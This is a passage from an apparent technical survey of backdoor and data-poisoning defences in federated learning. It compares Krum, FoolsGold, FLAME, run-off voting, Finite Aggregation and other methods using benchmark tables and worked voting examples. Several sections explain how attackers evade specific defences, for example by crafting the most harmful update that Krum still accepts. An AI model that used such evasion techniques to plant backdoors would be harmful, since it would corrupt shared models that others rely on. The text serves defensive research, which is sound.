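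FoolsGold assumes that attackers' updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do, but this may not hold when attackers have different goals. In *Act in Collusion*, such attackers' updates to the final layer were nearly at right angles to each other, so a similarity test on that layer would not have flagged them. Similarity also doesn't help detect a lone attacker, since there is no other attacker to compare it with.

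Lai and colleagues' measurements showed that data-poisoning clients may not look alike if their data is non-IID, even when they share a goal. With IID data, honest clients also resemble each other, and Ozdayi and colleagues found that FoolsGold gave every client nearly the same weight.

A single defence is less reliable when attackers have different goals. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out that one group might plant a backdoor while another tries to ruin the model in the same round, and a rule that stops one group may fail against the other. None of the defences they examined was safe in all the situations they tried. They propose a server that switches between rules as needed, but also present a new attack that remained effective against it.

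### What happens under common conditions

Most of these results come from tests that each team designed for its own method. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, re-ran attacks and defences in one framework. Ten per cent of clients were malicious, and the server selected clients at random. In the repeated attacks, malicious clients could poison their data over a period of 300 rounds without enlarging their updates. In the one-round attacks, all malicious clients took part once and enlarged their updates. These are the success rates for a fixed patch, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack where it was repeated:

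| Rule | CIFAR-10, repeated | FEMNIST, repeated | CIFAR-10, one round | FEMNIST, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 65.2% | 99.4% | 87.6% |
| Median | 59.5% | 26.4% | 49.8% | 0.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0.2% | 75.8% | 0.6% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Limit on update length | 48.9% | 66.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

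The trimmed mean stopped enlarged updates almost completely but did worse than plain averaging against repeated attacks of ordinary size, as the earlier example with four agreeing attackers would suggest. Part of the gap may come from the server learning rate, which Dao and colleagues set to 0.1 wherever a method had one. They found elsewhere that a lower rate slows the attack and makes the backdoor last longer. If the trimmed mean had no such setting, its model would have both learned and lost the backdoor faster than FedAvg's. The durations fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor stayed above 50% success for 263 rounds after the attack under FedAvg, but for only 20 under the trimmed mean.

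Krum failed against the one-round attack on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum favors updates that are close to each other, and the enlarged updates were close together. Their claim that Krum is reliable against repeated attacks holds only for some triggers. When the attackers used rare natural images instead of a patch, the attack success rate on FEMNIST was 96.5% with Krum and 91.6% with FedAvg.

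The robust learning rate performed best overall in the table, but it was unstable on CIFAR-10. Attack success under the repeated patch attack peaked at 100% before ending at an average of 11.3%. The peak could mean that the backdoor worked for a while, or that the reversed steps briefly broke the model and made it predict the target class for every input.

FoolsGold's poor results may be partly due to the small number of attackers per round. With ten malicious clients among 100 and ten clients selected each round, only about 26% of rounds contain two or more attackers, so most rounds have no two malicious updates whose similarity FoolsGold could detect. But FoolsGold did just as badly in the one-round attack, where all the attackers were present.

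The same random selection weakened the distributed backdoor attack. Its success rate under FedAvg on CIFAR-10 was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for the undivided patch. Xie and colleagues had found that the split patch did better, but their attackers all took part together. Dao and colleagues also found that the split patch did better when all the attackers took part together.

### Detecting malicious updates

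Dao and colleagues also tested filters meant to remove malicious clients before averaging. On CIFAR-10, rounds with at least one attacker had about 1.5 attackers among ten clients on average, so about 15% of clients flagged at random would be malicious. Against the patch attack, only 4.1% of the clients flagged by a filter called FLAME were malicious, and it caught 11.5% of malicious updates. Attack success rose from 58.2% with no defence to 84.2% with FLAME, possibly because the filter mostly removed honest clients.

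Another filter, BackdoorIndicator, caught every malicious update in the distributed attack, but only 13.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious. Flagging every update would give almost the same figures.

Multi-Krum did far better, with 83% accuracy, and it reduced the patch attack's success rate to 12.2%. But the researchers gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have.

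No rule or filter was reliable against triggers that attackers optimise to suit the model. With the strongest such attack, IBA, Multi-Krum identified 82% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10, yet the attack succeeded every time. This is partly because IBA's trigger already fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. Neither removing poisoned updates nor voting over models that all make the same mistake can prevent those errors.

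*BackDFL* (2026) extends this kind of benchmark to federated learning without a central server, where no organisation has a single point at which to apply such a filter.

### When the attacker knows the rule

The attackers in *BackFed* don't know how the server combines updates. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, assume the worst case instead. Their attacker knows the rule, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with 20 clients and looked for the smallest number of attackers that could break each defence:

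| Defence | Attackers needed, out of 20 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% |
| Limit on update length | 1 | 90.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% |

Krum's condition allows eight attackers among 20 clients, but one was enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker sends the most harmful update that Krum will still select. This doesn't contradict Krum's proof, which limits how far the selected update can stray but doesn't rule out a backdoor.

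Median of means resembles a vote over groups of clients. In each round, the server randomly groups the clients, averages the updates within each group and takes the median of those averages for each parameter. One attacker failed, but two succeeded by enlarging their updates. Each parameter shifted only slightly, but a network has millions of parameters, and together the shifts planted the backdoor.

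In median of means, every client starts each round from the previous round's result, so the attackers' small gains accumulate in the shared model. A vote over separately trained models avoids this weakness because the groups never share a model. Neither *BackFed* nor *Hammer and Anvil* reports results for such a vote, so the size of this advantage in practice is unknown.

Fenaux and colleagues explain their results by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones. Filters and robust averages catch large deviations but let small ones through. Fine-tuning the model on clean data erases weak backdoors but leaves strong ones in place. An attacker facing only one of these defences can therefore adjust the size of its update to evade it. Adding a second defence of the same type doesn't help much, because it fails against the same attacks.

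They propose using one defence of each type, so that an update small enough to pass the filter is also weak enough for fine-tuning to erase. They report that fine-tuning paired with any one of Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics withstood every attack they tried. However, it is still a conjecture that no attack can evade both defences, since the tests covered only attacks that the designers thought of.

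The combination also needs a small clean dataset on the server. In the main example, this dataset had 2,000 images, which is 4% of the training data and slightly fewer than an average client holds. Fenaux and colleagues suggest using data from the public domain, volunteers or a trusted client. Dao and colleagues rule out clean server data in their tests because they consider it incompatible with federated learning's promise of privacy.

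## Can the vote be repaired?

A close vote is harder to overturn if every model votes between the two leading classes, or if more models are trained on overlapping data. Neither change helps against an attacker who controls more than half of the models, because those models outvote the rest either way. Other repairs change how the groups form or train, and some replace the vote with a different kind of guarantee.

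### A second round between the top two

A plain vote ignores every model whose answer is neither the winner nor the runner-up. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, make those models count by holding two rounds:

1. Each model votes for the class it scores highest. The two classes with the most votes go through.
2. Each model votes again, for whichever of those two it scores higher. The class with more votes wins.

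Their example has seven models, each trained on a separate part of one dataset, that classify a photo of a cat. One poisoned training example can turn a single model from "cat" to "dog" and change the plain vote, while the run-off takes at least two. Vote counts like these would give that result:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain vote after one model changes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
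| Second round | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Second round after one model changes | 4 | 3 | – | – |

The models that answered "deer" and "bird" both score "cat" above "dog", so their two votes go to "cat". A second changed model would make "dog" win 4–3.

### How an attacker can beat the run-off

The second round also gives an attacker more ways to win:

- It can make the runner-up win the second round, as in the example.
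- It can knock the leading class out in the first round by pushing two other classes ahead of it.
- It can push a third class past the runner-up in the first round, and then have that class beat the leader in the second. This can mean taking votes from the runner-up instead of the leader.

The guarantee has to hold against the cheapest of these. For the knockout, Rezaei and colleagues calculate the cost step by step. Let i and j be the leader's margins over two rivals, adding one to a margin if the leader also wins ties with that rival. Each captured model takes a vote from the leader and gives it to one rival, which narrows one margin by two and the other by one. The number of models the attacker needs is therefore:

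D(i, j) = 1 + min(D(i − 1, j − 2), D(i − 2, j − 1))

Once either margin is below two, D is half of the larger margin, rounded up.

The blurry photo from earlier has seven votes for "truck", three each for "bird", "cat" and "ship", and two each for "dog" and "deer". "Truck" loses ties to "bird", so two captured groups are enough to change the plain vote. If "truck" would beat any other class by at least 14–6 in a second round, beating it there takes four captured groups. But D(4, 4) is 3, so three can knock it out in the first round. If two of them switch from "truck" to "bird" and one to "cat", "bird" has five votes and "cat" and "truck" have four each, and "cat" goes through on the tie-break.

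The run-off therefore withstands two captured groups here instead of one. The knockout also takes more planning, because the captured groups must give different answers to the same photo. If every malicious client labels its patched photos "bird", the attacker needs four captured groups instead of three.

### Training several models on each example

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) keeps the plain vote but changes the training sets. Finite Aggregation splits the data into k × d smaller parts, rather than the k parts of Deep Partition Aggregation. It copies each part into d different training sets and trains k × d models. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, each model trains on about 1/k of the data, and each example is used to train 1/k of the models.

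The improvement comes from a less pessimistic proof. The proof for separate parts has to count every poisoned example as taking a vote from the winner. When the sets overlap, each example reaches d known models, some of which may not have voted for the winner.

In the paper's toy example, six models trained on separate parts of the data give three votes to "cat" and one each to "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned example can produce a 2–2 tie between "cat" and "dog". With overlapping training sets, there are twelve models, which vote 6–2–2–2, and each part of the data is used to train two of them. In this example, no part is used to train two models that both vote "cat". A poisoned example can therefore take at most one vote from "cat" while adding two to "dog", and "cat" still wins 5–4.

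The most a part can reduce the winner's lead over a rival is the sum, over its d models, of 2 for each model that votes for the winner, 1 for each that votes for a third class and 0 for each that already votes for the rival. The prediction is safe from m poisoned examples if, for every rival, the m largest of these sums add up to no more than the winner's lead, or one less than the lead if the rival wins ties.

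### How much the two repairs add

Both teams measured certified accuracy on centralised datasets. These are the largest gains, in percentage points:

| Comparison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation against separate parts | 3.05 | 3.87 | 4.77 |
| Run-off added to separate parts | 4.73 | 3.14 | 3.18 |
| Run-off added to Finite Aggregation | 4.79 | 4.73 | 3.54 |
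| Run-off with boosted models against Finite Aggregation | 12.84 | 27.68 | 13.79 |

The run-off helps most when the attacker can change many examples. On MNIST, for instance, it raised certified accuracy against 500 insertions or removals from 31.97% to 36.76%. When the attacker can change only a few, it sometimes does slightly worse than the plain vote, because it also uses the scores of models that misclassified the image, and those scores are less reliable.

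Better models account for most of the gain in the last row. "Boosted" means training many copies of each model with different random seeds and averaging their scores. Adding the run-off to boosted models raised certified accuracy by at most 3.70 points. The 27.68-point gain, from CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and 20 changes, also looks unusual. Going from 16 to 32 copies in that setting raised certified accuracy from 27.47% to 47.61%, but the same step on traffic signs, with the same number of parts and changes, added less than half a point.

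Of the two repairs, only Finite Aggregation requires extra training. It multiplies the training work by d, and its best results used a d of 32, which turns 50 models into 1,600. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, training for the run-off took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with a d of 16.

These figures are guarantees, so they don't show how either repair performs against real attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes the practical implications of this family of methods as unclear and tests Deep Partition Aggregation on a larger image dataset.

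### From examples to clients

Both proofs limit the number of poisoned examples, not the number of malicious clients. The run-off proof is easy to adapt to clients because, when the parts are separate, it relies only on each poisoned example affecting one model. In FLCert's disjoint groups, each malicious client also affects only one model, so the same formulas apply with clients in place of examples. The server already has the models' scores, so the run-off requires no extra work from the clients.

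The run-off may help less when clients hold different classes. The earlier photo received 12 votes for "truck", six for "bird" and two for "cat", so the plain vote withstands two malicious clients if "truck" loses ties. If both "cat" models rank "truck" above "bird", the second round is 14–6 and withstands three, provided that no third class comes closer to winning. But if neither model was trained on trucks, both may rank "bird" higher, making the second round 12–8, which withstands only one.

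A run-off might also let weak backdoors gain votes. Suppose a group model scores a patched truck 6 for "cat", 5 for "truck" and 4.5 for "bird". If a few mislabelled photos raise the "bird" score to 5.5, the model still chooses "cat" in a plain vote, but in a run-off between "truck" and "bird" it now chooses "bird". The proof allows for this because it treats any group with a malicious client as lost, but in practice the run-off could be easier to attack than the plain vote on some photos.

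Finite Aggregation's proof also applies to federated learning. It depends only on which parts the attacker has touched, so the server can hash clients into k × d parts and assign each part to d groups. A malicious client with a fixed ID touches one part and therefore affects d models instead of one, which the formula already includes.

In federated learning, however, the clients must do the extra work. With a d of 32, a phone would have to train 32 models and send 32 sets of updates, whereas in centralised training a data centre does the work. A smaller d may be practical for organisations. For example, 30 hospitals could form 30 overlapping groups of six instead of five separate ones, and each hospital would train six models. Both papers tested only centralised data, so the gains when clients are grouped this way are unknown.

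When the honest models agree, neither repair improves the guarantee. A unanimous vote has no ignored models for the run-off to use, and every part in Finite Aggregation trains only models that vote for the winner. Eleven well-placed clients can therefore still win a vote among 20 disjoint groups.

Attacks with many malicious clients can seriously damage a vote. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) reports an "attack impact" of 83.33% on FLCert on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, and 86.53% with 20%. These results don't necessarily contradict FLCert's proof. In Cao's own CIFAR-10 set-up, with 100 clients and 20 groups, 10% would be ten clients, enough to reach half of the groups if each were in a different group.

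### Counting the same attackers on every photo

Another improvement is to calculate certified accuracy less cautiously, without changing the models or the vote. Wang and colleagues also calculated a figure for an attacker who must poison the same examples for every test photo, instead of choosing new ones each time. If an attacker can change either of two predictions but not both, the usual figure is 0% and this one is 50%.

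The difference was small for a single poisoned example. On CIFAR-10 with 50 separate parts, the figure rose from 67.85% to 68.79%. Wang and colleagues call the calculation inefficient, because it has to check every combination of parts that the attacker might reach.

With few client groups, though, the calculation is easy. Twenty groups have 1,140 combinations of three and 184,756 combinations of ten, and the server only has to recount stored votes for each. An operator could therefore find the worst case for a whole test set without retraining. With 500 groups, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check.

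### Mixing clients within groups

Group models make fewer mistakes unrelated to the attack if each group has a good mix of data. If one group has only the digits 0 and 1 and another only 2 and 3, neither model learns to tell a 1 from a 2. A 2 that looks like a 1 may then get one vote for 1 and one for 2.

Nakada and colleagues therefore spread similar clients across different groups. Before the main training, every client trains the initial model for one pass over its data and sends the server its update. The server clusters similar updates, on the assumption that they come from clients with similar data, and forms groups that each include clients from as many clusters as possible. The groups then train separately, using a method that corrects for differences between clients' data, and vote as usual.

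This grouping method withstood nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping and improved protection against real attacks by about 11%. The tests covered an extreme case in which clients had either the same classes or none in common. The server also needs to see each client's first update, so it can't use ordinary secure aggregation at that stage.

The guarantee also assumes that a malicious client doesn't change the membership of the groups, because it counts only one lost group per malicious client. But a client that sends a misleading first update could change the clusters and move honest clients into different groups. This would change several group models, including some with no malicious client. The guarantee is better justified against clients that an attacker takes over after the groups have formed.

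### Better training inside each group

The server can also use a more robust training rule inside each group. Cao and colleagues compared five rules with 200 groups on MNIST. Averaging, the median and the trimmed mean gave similar certified accuracy. Krum's certified accuracy was lower because it keeps only one client's update, which makes its models less accurate.

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced in 2021, was the best rule when few clients were malicious. The server holds a small clean dataset, 100 images in this test, and uses it to compute its own update. The server then gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own.

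Cao and colleagues attribute FLTrust's advantage to the clean images, which help small groups train better models. Filtering out malicious updates does not strengthen the proven guarantee, since the proof assumes that one malicious client controls its group under any aggregation rule. A robust rule could still make groups harder to control in practice. But Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, and with groups of two, Cao's team could not use Krum, the median or the trimmed mean.

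FLTrust might also let some poisoned updates through. Suppose the server's update is (3, 0) and a client's is (3, 1), where the second parameter responds to the patch. FLTrust measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which here is 0.95 out of a possible 1. The client looks trustworthy because most of its training was honest. Even so, FLTrust withstood Cao's attacks with or without a vote, so an operator with good clean data may gain little measured protection from voting.

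Getting that data can be difficult. Liu, Shan and colleagues point out in *LiD-FL* that it has to represent the clients' data well, and that applications with strict privacy requirements may not have any such data.

### A guarantee for limited poisoning

CRFL, which Xie, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, guarantees that a single shared model's prediction will stay the same if poisoning shifts the model's parameters only a little. The server limits the size of the parameters and adds random noise to them. To make a prediction, it creates many noisy copies of the model and takes their most common answer. The noise hides most of the difference caused by a small shift.

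The proof can limit that shift only by restricting the attack. It covers malicious clients that train on backdoored data and all send enlarged updates in the same round, provided the total change to their data is small enough. Cao and colleagues object that a malicious client can change its data by any amount, so in their comparison, which used 1,000 noisy copies, they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client.

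That zero concerns a different question from CRFL's proof. A limit on changes to the data reasonably describes an attacker who adds a faint patch to a few photos. But the server can't see the data, so it can't tell whether a client has stayed within the limit.

### When most clients are malicious

A single answer can't be trustworthy when malicious clients outnumber honest ones and the server has no clean data. List-decodable learning instead returns several models, at least one of which should be good. *LiD-FL* applies this idea to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models, and each round works like this:

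1. The server sends a random model from the list to a random client.
2. The client trains it and returns an update, which the server uses to create one more candidate.
3. Every client receives all q + 1 candidates and votes for the one with the lowest error on its own data.
4. The server drops the candidate with the fewest votes.

The list must have at least 1/γ models, rounded down, where γ is the honest share of clients. If 40% of clients are honest, the list has two models and each vote has three candidates. The candidate in last place can have at most a third of the votes, so a candidate chosen by all the honest clients stays on the list.

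The convergence proof assumes that clients have similar data and that the training problem is strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Training a neural network is not strongly convex. The proof also seems to understate how many clients are needed, because one step drops a square. Suppose 40% of clients are honest, the list has two models, each error estimate is accurate with 99% probability, and the allowed chance of failure over 1,000 rounds is 5%. The published formula gives a minimum of about 90 clients, but restoring the square raises it to about 660.

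*LiD-FL* (2024) reports experiments with 35 clients. When 60% of them were malicious, the best model on the list, a neural network, classified at least 71% of handwritten characters correctly under each of six attacks. Four other methods, including averaging and the median, each fell to 1% accuracy or less under their worst attack. When the malicious clients voted at random among the worse candidates, the lowest accuracy of the list's best model fell to 60%.

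None of the six attacks planted a backdoor. Honest clients judge models by their results on ordinary photos, as in Mazetto and Zarpelão's system, so they could keep a backdoored model on the list. They couldn't identify it by testing the final models on their own data. Sending every candidate to every client in each round also requires a lot of communication, especially since only one client trains at a time.

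### What other recent proofs cover

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) extends voting to systems that learn by trial and error, such as robots. As in FLCert, the groups are disjoint, and each trains its own policy for choosing actions. If the possible actions form a fixed list, the policies vote. If an action is one or more numbers, such as a steering angle, the system takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the policies' outputs.

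For a single number, this is the ordinary median. If five policies choose angles of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees, the result is 2. If an attacker captures the first two and makes them choose 90 degrees, the result becomes 4. The proof limits how far the action can move, but the action can still change.

Two other defences rely on clean data held by the server. The defence in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) requires only one honest client besides the server. *VFEFL* (2025) combines clean server data with encryption that protects clients' privacy, and its proof allows any number of malicious clients.

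| Defence | What the proof limits | Malicious clients allowed | Main requirement or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakada and colleagues | Changes to a prediction | Up to half the vote margin | Clients' first updates, and groups that attackers can't rearrange |
| Fang and colleagues, fixed list of actions | Changes to the chosen action | Up to half the vote margin | A separate policy for each group |
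| Fang and colleagues, numerical actions | Distance the action moves | Fewer than half the number of groups | A separate policy for each group |
| *LiD-FL* | Error of the best model on the list | Any share, if the server knows a minimum honest share | Similar data, and several models sent to every client |
| Kritharakis and colleagues | Shortfall from the best possible model | All but one | Clean server data |
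| *VFEFL* | Distance from the best parameters | Any number | Clean server data and a strongly convex problem |

The last three tolerate far more malicious clients, but their proofs, like those for robust averaging rules, don't rule out a backdoor. Only the defences that vote on a fixed set of answers guarantee the prediction for a photo with a patch.
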